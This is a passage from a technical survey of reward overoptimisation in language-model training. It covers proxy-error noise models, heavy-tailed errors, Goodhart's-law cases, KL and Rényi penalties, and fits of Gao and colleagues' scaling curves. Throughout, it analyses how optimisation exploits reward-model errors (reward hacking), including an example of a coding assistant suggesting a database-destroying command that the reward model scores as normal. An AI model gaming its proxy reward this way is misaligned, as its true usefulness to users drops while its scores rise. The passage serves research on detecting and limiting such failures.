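U is the proxy reward, V the true reward and X the error, each varying over the responses that the starting model might give. Optimisation selects responses with a high U. Some of these are good and others are ordinary responses whose error happens to be high, and the distribution of X determines the mix. Unlike a proof that hacking is possible, this account predicts a whole curve of true reward from quantities that one can estimate before training starts.

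### Normally distributed errors

Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed, both with mean zero. The formula that Gao and colleagues give for the expected gain in true reward then follows in a few steps. Write V as a multiple of U plus a remainder, V = kU + W, and choose k so that W is uncorrelated with U. The covariance of V and U is Var(V), and the variance of U is Var(V) + Var(X), so

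k = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent. W therefore averages zero at every value of U, and the expected true reward is k times the proxy reward.

If both variances are 1, k is one half and the proxy has a standard deviation of 1.41. The best of 16 responses lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which is a proxy gain of 2.50 and a true gain of 1.25. The best of 256 lies on average 2.83 standard deviations above the mean, which is a proxy gain of 4.00 and a true gain of 2.00. If the error had nine times the variance of the true reward, k would be only 0.1, but true reward would still rise with every increase in n.

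The model never predicts a fall in the gold score, so the fall that Gao and colleagues measured contradicts it. Even a gradual flattening would count against it, because the model predicts that the expected gold score rises with the proxy score at a constant slope, k. An experimenter can estimate k by regressing gold scores on proxy scores among the starting model's responses, then use it to predict the expected gold score at every higher proxy score.

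Allowing the error to correlate with the true reward does not help much. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the factor for jointly normal variables with covariance c:

(Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c)

If true reward has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the factor is −0.25, so true reward falls from the start. But the relation is a straight line for any covariance, so true reward cannot rise and then fall when it and the error are jointly normal.

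### Errors with heavy tails

The probability of extreme values falls very quickly in a normal distribution, where exceeding five standard deviations is about 110 times less likely than exceeding four. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it falls more slowly than any exponential. A standard example is the Pareto distribution with exponent 2, where the chance of exceeding x is 1/x² for x above 1, so doubling x makes exceeding it only four times less likely, however large x is.

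Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the KL penalty used in RLHF can fail because of this difference. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. They build such a policy by making the rare responses that score above a high threshold slightly more likely.

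With the Pareto distribution above, a reward over one million has a probability of 10⁻¹². Suppose a new policy raises this to 0.1% and otherwise behaves as before. The average reward increases by at least 1,000, and by about 2,000 if the responses above the threshold keep their relative frequencies. The cost is

0.001 × log(10⁻³ / 10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × log(0.999) ≈ 0.020 nats

Favouring responses with more extreme rewards can raise the average reward with less KL divergence. Raising the probability of a reward over one billion to one in 10,000 adds at least 100,000 to the average and takes about 0.003 nats of divergence. If the error is independent of the true reward, the favoured responses are of ordinary quality, so true reward does not change.

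This cannot happen with a normal distribution. Raising its mean by m standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least m²/2 nats, so 0.02 nats allows a gain of at most 0.2 standard deviations, and a gain of 1,000 standard deviations would require 500,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if error and true reward are independent and light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty makes true reward grow without limit.

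The negative result is about which policies exist, and no ordinary training run would sample a response with a probability of 10⁻¹². Best-of-n sampling cannot produce such a policy at any practical n, because it makes a response at most n times likelier. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and they think proxy reward and KL are more likely to grow together.

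Heavy-tailed errors can still spoil best-of-n sampling, but more gradually. Kwa and colleagues simulated it with n up to 65,536 and errors independent of true reward. With normal errors, true reward rose throughout. With heavy-tailed errors (lognormal or Student-t), it rose and then fell in all six combinations they tried, and in five of them the decline began at roughly n = 100 to 1,000. In most of these simulations the error had half the standard deviation of the true reward, so a proxy can be fairly accurate on typical responses and still fail under selection.

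They also trained a language model, Pythia 1B, on a deliberately heavy-tailed reward. The true reward was a reward model's score, and the proxy reward was that score plus an error based on how many times "the" appeared. The training code adjusted the KL penalty to target a fixed divergence. Midway through training, the responses were still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later they consisted largely of "the", and the proxy reward exceeded one billion. The model reached this extreme gradually, without having to sample it at the start. The experiment shows that a heavy tail can cause this failure in RLHF, but it is not evidence that real reward models have one, because the researchers added the tail themselves.

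### Strong, weak and benign cases

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where optimising a proxy is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi sharpen these definitions and add a benign case. They model optimisation as keeping only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold.

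| Case | Average true reward as the threshold rises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Approaches its maximum, and stays correlated with the proxy | Heavy-tailed true reward, independent light-tailed error |
| Benign | Approaches its maximum, but the correlation fades | Normal true reward and normal error |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Light-tailed true reward, independent heavy-tailed error |
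| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed error that is largest when true reward is low |

In the benign case, with equal variances and independent normal errors, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.71 over all responses. Among responses more than four standard deviations above the mean proxy score, it is only about 0.2 because their proxy scores are nearly the same, but their true reward is still far above average. A test for hacking therefore has to measure the average true reward of top-scoring responses, since a weak correlation among them is not evidence of hacking.

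In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong case, the true reward averages 1 and cannot go below 0, and the error tends to be larger when the true reward is lower. If the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², then keeping only responses with a proxy reward above 100 leaves an average true reward of about 0.0001. If the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, a lighter tail, the average is about 0.000001. They conclude that true reward falls faster when the tail is lighter, which is correct at a fixed threshold. But with the lighter tail, only one response in a million scores above 100, compared with one in 10,000 with the heavier tail. When the same fraction of responses is kept, true reward falls by about the same amount with either tail.

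Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the strong case is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, because real errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. But the strong case also depends on a narrow condition. The largest errors have to fall on the worst responses, and how often they do has to be established empirically.

### Errors that depend on the true reward

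Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors lead to clearly different outcomes only when the error is independent of the true reward. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) derives what happens in best-of-n sampling as n grows when the true reward is bounded, as it is for answers that are either right or wrong. With independent normal errors, the true reward approaches its maximum. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exactly exponential, it levels off below the maximum, and with heavy-tailed errors it returns to the starting average.

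If the errors are normally distributed but their spread depends on the true reward, then as n grows, the true reward of the best-of-n choice approaches the level where the errors are widest. If that level is below average, best-of-n ends up worse than choosing at random. In one simulated case where true reward fell, the proxy's rank accuracy was still 0.828, so a good score on a ranking benchmark does not rule out such a fall.

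Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give the most usable version of this result. Suppose correct answers have normally distributed proxy scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers have μ_w and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with n and then falls towards zero. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

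n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

Suppose rewards for correct answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and rewards for wrong answers have a mean of 0. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.3, n* is about 260. If it is 1.2, n* is about 270,000, and few experiments would draw enough samples to detect the fall in accuracy. The formula is only a rough guide to where accuracy peaks, but it shows that the outcome depends sharply on small differences in spread and that accuracy can fall without heavy tails.

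An unbiased proxy can still be unsafe to optimise. Kwa and colleagues show this with a true reward that follows a standard normal distribution and an error that always averages zero. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and vanishes outside that range. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from responses within the range. Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit of true reward as the proxy score rises. The calculation seems to give 1, because selection still favours the top of the range. In either case, true reward no longer grows without limit, as it would if the error were independent of it.

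Kwa and colleagues also use dependence to explain the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed. They add that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors where open models do not, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models too. The fall alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so several groups have tried to measure the tails directly.

### Measuring the tails of reward models

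Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a model based on Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions, and for Starling they also applied the Hill estimator, a standard tool for heavy tails. The estimator averages the logarithms of the ratios between the highest scores and a cut-off score just below them. For a Pareto tail with exponent 2, the estimate settles near 0.5, while for a light tail it keeps changing as the cut-off moves.

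The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores on text from Llama. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The Llama text is the more relevant sample because RLHF starts from a model that writes text, so the result suggests that the scores have light tails.

Sampling gives little information about very rare responses, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The sequences they found were extremely improbable under Llama and scored only modestly higher than Llama's ordinary text. A policy that produced the best of them 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain about 0.02 in average reward. In the Pareto example, by contrast, a policy gains an enormous amount of reward with little KL divergence. But the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences,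 and Kwa and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out heavy tails.

Later results for newer reward models are mostly consistent with this. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B's scores for a small Llama model's attempts at problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. In all nine additional distributions it plotted, the scores as a whole were skewed or had several peaks, but the top 20% fitted the tail of a normal curve. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on the kinds of prompt they were trained for. However, the same Skywork model showed a heavier upper tail when they trained a policy to attack it. The shape of the tail depends on both the reward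 model and the source of the responses, and training changes that source.

These measurements also have limited precision. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives the standard error of a common estimate of tail shape as (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of scores above the cut-off. The shape ξ is 0 for an exponential tail and 1/a for a Pareto tail with exponent a. The top 1% of 16,000 scores is 160, which gives a standard error of about 0.08. A Pareto tail with exponent 10 has a ξ of 0.1, so 160 scores are too few to distinguish it reliably from an exponential tail. The paper also shows that even textbook setups can produce several kinds of false positive, so an apparent heavy tail needs as much scrutiny as an apparent light one.

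A deeper problem is that the weight of the tail depends on the scale of the scores. Taking the exponential of a normally distributed score makes it lognormal, which is heavy-tailed, but leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, so best-of-n would pick the same responses and obtain the same true reward. Adding a constant to every score also changes the Hill estimate, and reward model scores have no natural zero. Tail weight predicts the results of selection only if the scores are in the same units as the true reward.

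Even a perfectly measured light tail in the proxy would not show that the errors are light-tailed. Suppose a coding assistant very occasionally suggests a command that destroys a database. The true reward is enormously negative, but the reward model gives the response an ordinary score because the command looks normal. The error (proxy minus true reward) is then enormous, but it doesn't show up in the proxy scores. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that heavy-tailed errors and true rewards can cancel in this way, but consider it unusual. A light-tailed proxy rules out unlimited proxy gains at almost no KL divergence, but it does not establish that true reward will improve.

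A better test measures the true reward at each level of the proxy. Gui and colleagues rank the responses to a prompt by proxy score and let Q(u) be the average true reward at quantile u, so that Q(0.99) describes responses at the 99th percentile. The average true reward of best-of-n is then

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1

They prove that V(n) cannot have more turning points than Q(u). If true reward keeps rising up to the highest proxy scores, more selection from the same starting model cannot make true reward fall. This check uses only ranks, so rescaling the scores has no effect, and it doesn't assume that errors are independent. But it needs true rewards for many responses near the top, because at n = 64 almost half of the selected responses come from the top 1%.

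Gui and colleagues applied this to public data with 32 responses per prompt, covering 65 combinations of task and reward model. Failures in the tail were rare, and all were in code generation. In a separate test, they drew 256 answers per mathematics problem and scored them with four reward models. Accuracy never showed a statistically supported fall when the reward model was given both question and answer. It did fall clearly when a reward model called Tulu was given only the answers to problems from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Accuracy then peaked at n = 4 and was six percentage points lower at n = 256. But the fall disappeared when the input kept its usual format with the question masked, so the unusual format may have caused it.

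This is the best direct evidence that ordinary selection with current kinds of reward model usually does no harm. But the range is modest, since 32 responses correspond to at most 2.5 nats and 256 to at most 4.5. A rising curve cannot be extrapolated beyond the number of responses sampled. In Gui and colleagues' simulations, for example, errors from a Student-t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom produced no fall up to n = 512, although in theory a fall must eventually occur.

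### Replacing the KL penalty

KL is cheap to evade because a response can become a billion times likelier and add little to the divergence if the new policy still gives it rarely. Zhang and colleagues replace KL with the Rényi divergence, which for an order α above 1 is

D_α(π ‖ π₀) = 1/(α − 1) × log of the average over π₀ of (π/π₀)^α

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. At α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), so it is closely related to the penalty Laidlaw and colleagues recommend. In the Pareto example, raising the probability of a reward over one million from 10⁻¹² to 0.1% produces a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 13.8, the log of the squared probability ratio (10¹⁸) times the starting probability (10⁻¹²).

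The two penalties also lead to different optimal policies. A KL penalty multiplies a response's starting probability by an exponential function of its reward. With a Rényi constraint of order 2, the multiplier is usually proportional to how far the reward exceeds some threshold, and zero below it. If two responses exceed the threshold by 1 and by 11, the second's multiplier is 11 times the first's under the Rényi constraint, but e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the first's under a KL penalty with a coefficient of 1.

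Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget keeps the gain in proxy reward finite if, for some θ above 0, the chance of a reward beyond t shrinks at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to constants. This condition allows some heavy tails, those with θ below 1, but Pareto tails shrink too slowly to meet it for any θ, so the theorem does not cover the example above. For α = 2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the gain whenever the variance is finite, which for a Pareto tail requires an exponent above 2. Both results limit how far the proxy reward can inflate, but neither guarantees any gain in true reward.

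To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters against a small reward model and used a stronger one as the gold reward. They made the tail heavier by raising the size of each reward to the power 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. With these altered rewards, the gold reward rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but generally rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. Adding heavy-tailed noise to the rewards instead gave the same pattern.

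This supports the claim that tail weight and the choice of penalty interact. The comparison is confounded, though, because the penalty coefficient was 1 throughout and the Rényi divergence of a given policy never decreases as α rises. Higher orders therefore penalised the same policy at least as heavily, and some of the improvement may have come from the policy changing less. Zhang and colleagues do report that gold reward kept rising with proxy reward under the Rényi penalties, over the range those runs reached. A fairer test would tune each coefficient until the runs reached the same proxy reward, including the levels at which the KL runs collapsed.

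Another test is to compare how the power transformation affects reinforcement learning and best-of-n. The transformation preserves the order of the rewards, so best-of-n must select the same responses before and after it. If tail weight causes the collapse through the size of the rewards, the transformation should change the outcome of reinforcement learning but not the best-of-n curve.

### Rewards with an upper limit

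A bounded reward cannot produce the runaway gains of the Pareto example, but true reward can still fall. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses:

| Response | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.88 under the starting model. Best-of-4 raises the average true reward from 0.74 to 0.84, mostly by avoiding the fair response. By n = 64, best-of-n selects the hack 73% of the time and the average true reward has dropped to 0.54. This drop comes from a systematic error that favours one bad response, though none of the errors is large.

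Some researchers still describe bounded rewards as having tails. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) converts each reward r, which lies between 0 and 1, to 1/(1 − r) and then applies the Hill estimator. The result measures how concentrated the scores are near 1, and a "heavy" tail means that near-perfect scores are common. It does not imply enormous errors, so the estimate is not comparable with those of Kwa and colleagues.

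When the verifier's reward and the true reward are both either 0 or 1, the error can't be independent of the true reward unless the verifier never errs or every response has the same true reward. An error of +1 occurs only when a wrong response passes, which requires a true reward of 0, and an error of −1 occurs only when a correct response fails, which requires a true reward of 1. Hacking under such a reward therefore has to come from the behaviours that the verifier wrongly accepts.

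What remains of the noise model predicts that, on any one prompt, hacks will make up a constant share of accepted responses. Suppose the starting model solves the problem 20% of the time, hacks the verifier 5% of the time and otherwise fails. Hacks are then 5 out of every 25 accepted responses, or 20%. Best-of-n treats all accepted responses alike, so true reward climbs from 20% towards 80% as n grows and never falls. The ideal policies under KL and Rényi penalties also adjust probabilities by reward alone, so they raise the probability of every accepted response by the same factor. The hacked share on that prompt should therefore stay at 20% however long training continues.

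The share of accepted responses that are hacks has to be measured one prompt at a time, because the overall share can rise while the share on each prompt stays the same. Suppose a model solves an easy prompt half the time without ever hacking, and hacks an impossible one 1% of the time. With equal numbers of attempts at both, the overall hacked share starts at about 2%. If training makes the model pass every time on each, the overall share reaches 50%, although it has stayed at 0% on the first prompt and 100% on the second. If the hacked share rises within single prompts by more than sampling error, training is favouring some accepted responses over others that earn the same reward. To explain that, a formal model has to include how training spreads particular behaviours, not only the distribution of rewards.

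## Fitting the curve of true reward in RLHF

A noise model starts from assumptions about errors and derives a curve of true reward. One can also work the other way round, by measuring the curve and then asking which theories could have produced it. Gao and colleagues did this in 2022, and later work still uses their two formulas as the point of comparison. They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and set the starting model's average gold score to zero. The gold score R then followed

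R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The coefficient α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downwards. Both come from fitting the data, and each method has its own values.

Gao and colleagues optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, using the gold model and proxies described earlier. For reinforcement learning, they used proximal policy optimization with no KL penalty. They left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which performed near chance and did not fit the trend.

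Under best-of-n, α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. Under reinforcement learning, the same α fit every proxy, and β fell as the proxies grew. These trends make it possible to predict the curve for a proxy of a new size. The size of the language model mattered much less. When a 6-billion-parameter model replaced the smaller one, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL and the gap between proxy and gold scores barely changed, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

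### Locating the peak

To fit the best-of-n formula, one regresses the average gold score R on d and d² with no constant term. As a quick visual check, a plot of R/d against d should be a straight line with intercept α and slope −β. For reinforcement learning, the check plots R/d against log d instead. Measurements at different n reuse the same pool of responses, so they are not independent, and error bars should come from resampling whole prompts.

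The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 4 gives an n of about 147. The gold score would return to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples. One of Gao and colleagues' captions gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is the value of d at which the maximum occurs.

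The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), so its peak is much more sensitive to errors in the fit than the best-of-n peak. If β rises from 0.25 to 0.3 while α stays at 1, the best-of-n peak moves from 4 nats to 2.8, and the reinforcement learning peak moves from 403 nats to 106. A curve fitted only to data from before the peak is therefore a poor guide to where reinforcement learning should stop.

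The formulas describe averages over many prompts. The gold score for a single prompt can rise, fall and rise again while the average follows a smooth curve. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, at −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was a pothole, at 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, which is the correct answer, so the gold score is not the true reward.

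### How strong the evidence for the formulas is

The best-of-n formula passed the advance test described earlier, in which n went from 1,000 to 60,000. The formula's variable is d, which rose only from 2.4 to 3.2, or about 30%, so the extrapolation was shorter than it looks when measured in n.

The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. Gao and colleagues fitted it to the low-KL part of each run and checked it against the rest, but they had already seen the full curves when they chose the form. The formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right near the start of training. When they replaced log d with log(1 + d), which gives a finite slope, the formula extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried a power of d, but it needed an extra coefficient, and the best fits had exponents so small that it was nearly the same as the logarithm.

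The two formulas are hard to tell apart over a limited range of KL. Suppose the gold score is exactly d(1 − 0.25d), and a researcher instead fits d(0.81 − 0.49 log d). Between 1 and 9 nats of KL, the curves differ by at most about 0.07, compared with a peak score of 1. At 16 nats, the scores are 0 and 0.52. More accurate measurements within the original range would help, but extending the range separates the formulas much faster. Extending the range is practical for reinforcement learning but not for best-of-n, where KL grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples.

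*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) found the same general shape, with best-of-n improving the gold score up to a point and then lowering it. The gold model had 2.8 billion parameters and was trained on 9,600 human-preference entries. The proxies had 1 billion parameters and were trained on the first 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 of those entries. Their average rank correlations with the gold model were only 0.19 to 0.36, so the result is evidence that weak proxies fail under selection, and weaker evidence about good ones.

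### What the fall rules out

The early rise is close to what normally distributed scores would produce. The best of n draws from a standard normal distribution averages slightly less than √(2 log n), a classical result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyse best-of-n. The KL divergence is log n minus nearly 1, so d also grows roughly with √(log n). The ratio of the average maximum to d is 1.28 at n = 2, 1.30 at n = 16 and 1.33 at n = 1,000, so the proxy score should rise almost linearly with d.

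If the proxy's error is independent normal noise, the expected gold gain is a constant fraction of the proxy gain. The gold score must then follow an almost straight line, like the proxy score, and β should be zero or very slightly negative. Gao and colleagues found a positive β and a gold score that eventually falls, which no noise variance can produce.

The model could still be right about the first part of the curve, and this can be tested without fitting α. If gold scores for the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation r with the proxy, α should be about 1.3r. A correlation of 0.6 would give an α of about 0.8. A large mismatch would suggest that the simple noise model fails even before the gold score starts to fall.

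In Gao and colleagues' best-of-n runs, the proxy scores bent slightly downwards when plotted against d, and no formula the researchers tried, including a straight line, fitted them satisfactorily. A heavy upper tail would bend the scores upwards. With a Pareto distribution of exponent 2, for example, the average best score grows roughly fourfold between n = 16 and n = 256, while d grows by 57%. The runs therefore show no sign of heavy-tailed proxy scores, although we cannot tell from this how the errors are distributed.

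### Why a good fit does not identify the cause

Gao and colleagues interpret their coefficients using Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. They attribute the difference between the slope of the proxy score and α to regressional Goodhart, and β mostly to extremal Goodhart, which occurs as selection moves responses away from those the proxy was trained on. On this reading, β is smaller for larger proxies because they are more robust on unfamiliar responses.

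This is plausible, but the fit does not test it, because β measures how much the average gold score bends regardless of the cause. Yano and colleagues showed that a proxy can produce a rise and fall even on familiar responses if its scores vary more for wrong answers than for correct ones. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) instead derives a best amount of optimisation from a bound with two terms. One term allows true reward to grow with KL, and the other measures the error from using the proxy in place of the true reward. Balancing the two terms gives an optimum, but such a bound does not show that true reward falls beyond it.

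An intervention would be more informative. Suppose that a developer stops training at intervals, collects fresh labels on the current model's responses, and trains a new reward model each time. Gao and colleagues work out what their formula implies if k rounds each cover a distance of d/k:

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining over k rounds should therefore add βd log k to the gold score compared with a single round. With β = 0.25 and d = 4, four rounds would add about 1.4. The calculation assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, so it cannot hold for arbitrarily many rounds. If fresh labels did not reduce the fall in gold score, that would count against the explanation based on unfamiliar responses, even if the original curve fitted well.

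### The same shape without a separate reward model

Direct alignment algorithms are a useful comparison because they skip the reward model. They train a language model on pairs of responses, making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), treats a penalty coefficient times log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) as an implicit reward for response y to prompt x, and fits this reward to the preferences. Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model.

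In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using seven penalty strengths for each method. Instead of a gold score, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

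The win rate generally rose and then fell as KL increased. With weak penalties, it often peaked after the model had seen only a quarter of the data. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no decline under IPO. The curves were similar with Gemma 2 2B and with another dataset of human preferences.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, which has the same shape as their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support using d as the horizontal axis but don't distinguish between the two formulas. With 256 evaluation prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences in curvature are hard to detect.

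The fall may also have a different cause in direct alignment. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model scores new responses throughout training, including some unlike anything it learned from. Direct alignment has no such scoring step, and Rafailov and colleagues point to the loss function, which leaves much of the model's behaviour undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the data contain two contradictory comparisons, one preferring A to B and the other preferring B to A. DPO's loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. The model can therefore minimise it by giving each a probability of 50%, or by giving nearly all the probability to C, which nobody has evaluated, and splitting the rest equally between A and B.

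They demonstrated this with a small recurrent network that chose paths through a tree. Trained on a single preference, the network moved substantial probability to paths outside the data under all three methods. This shows that the mechanism can operate, but not that it caused the decline in the summarisation models. Because these methods use no separate reward model, a curve shaped like Gao and colleagues' is not enough to show that a model has exploited errors in one. The methods also provide no separate proxy score whose rise one can check, and for DPO and SLiC the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs had little relation to the win rate.

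### Reading the curve from the proxy's ranking

Many mechanisms lead to similar curves under best-of-n because drawing more responses makes it more likely that the proxy has overrated the selected response. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

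Their account depends only on how true reward changes along the proxy's ranking of the starting model's responses. They distinguish four cases by what happens at the two ends:

| Lowest proxy scores | Highest proxy scores | True reward as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| True reward rises with rank | True reward rises with rank | Keeps rising |
| True reward rises with rank | True reward falls with rank | Rises, then falls |
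| True reward falls with rank | True reward rises with rank | Falls, then rises |
| True reward falls with rank | True reward falls with rank | Falls from the start |

For example, let u be a response's position in the ranking, from 0 to 1, and suppose its average true reward is u − u¹⁰⁰. True reward then rises up to about the 95th percentile and drops to zero at the very top. The average of uᵏ among best-of-n winners is n/(n + k), so the average true reward is

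V(n) = n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 100)

The value rises from 0.49 at n = 1 to 0.82 at n = 10, then falls to 0.49 at n = 100 and 0.09 at n = 1,000.

Gao and colleagues' formula, d(α − βd), fits this curve surprisingly well, though not exactly. When fitted to the change from n = 1 at seven values of n between 2 and 1,000, it accounts for about 97% of the variation (R² ≈ 0.97). As n grows, however, V(n) levels off near zero, while the formula falls without limit. The example makes no assumption about why the proxy overrates the responses it scores highest, so we cannot infer the reason from the high R².

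The best-of-n curve can turn more than once even when true reward is bounded, contrary to Khalaf and colleagues' stronger claim that it turns at most once. Suppose the true reward is 0 for the bottom half of the ranking, 1 from there to the 98th percentile, 0 from the 98th to the 99.99th, and 1 for the top 0.01%. Average true reward rises from 0.48 at n = 1 to 0.87 at n = 5, falls to about 0.03 at n = 256, and rises again to 0.63 at n = 10,000. The claim holds when true reward turns at most once along the ranking. This follows from Karlin's variation-diminishing theorem, a general result about sign changes that Khalaf and colleagues use in their proof.

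The account also does not make hacking inevitable, although Khalaf and colleagues use that word for their theorem. True reward may keep rising all the way to the top of the ranking. Even if it falls there, the decline may affect so few responses that no practical n would reveal it.

Khalaf and colleagues' main experiment used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model as the starting model and a reward model trained on human preferences as the gold model. The proxies had only 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either clean labels or 25% of the labels corrupted. They then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the gold score rose and then fell, while in others the proxy conflicted with the gold score throughout and the starting model did best. Proxies this small are more likely to fail, so these runs are weak evidence of how often large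 reward models fail.

Researchers can also use the ranking to choose n. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, uses a calibration sample with both proxy and gold scores to solve for the n at which further selection stops helping. Yano and colleagues propose a criterion that needs only proxy scores, but it is designed for cases where those scores separate correct from incorrect answers. A prediction from the ranking is more useful for testing than a fitted curve because new data can contradict it. If V(n) calculated from one set of responses differs from the curve measured on a fresh set, either the sample was too small or the ranking has changed.

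### How the peak depends on preference data

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but they could not describe the effect as neatly as the effect of proxy size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models barely improved on chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a law for the best gold score that a given amount of data can support. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the gain in gold reward grows roughly with

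√(min(K, log M))

Their theory imagines a large collection of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The policy sees the M comparisons and then chooses a suitable response. Whatever reward model it uses, its average gain is at most

σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

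The part of the bound that involves K comes from a standard inequality. A policy that ignores the rewards gets the average reward, and a policy within K nats of it gains at most K/t + tσ²/2 over that average, for every positive t. This limit is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The part that involves M comes from counting responses. M comparisons include at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. Because rewards are independent, the data contain no information about any other response, and choosing one gives an average reward. The policy can therefore gain only by choosing responses in the data. Even if it always chose the best of them, the average gain would be at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

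To show that the bound is nearly attainable, Aouad and colleagues rank about √(2M) responses by comparing every pair once. The policy draws a random subset of suitable responses, small enough to stay within the KL budget, and picks the highest-ranked one. For large budgets, the gain is about σ√(2 min(K, log(p√(2M)))). Since log √M is half of log M, this is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound in the limit. The same scaling holds with noisy labels, but the guaranteed gain is smaller.

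For example, if p = 0.01 and M = 100,000, then log(1 + 2pM) is 7.6, so the gain cannot exceed 3.9σ, and a KL budget above 7.6 nats cannot raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it to about 4.45σ, an increase of 14%, so preference data has steeply diminishing returns if the law is right.

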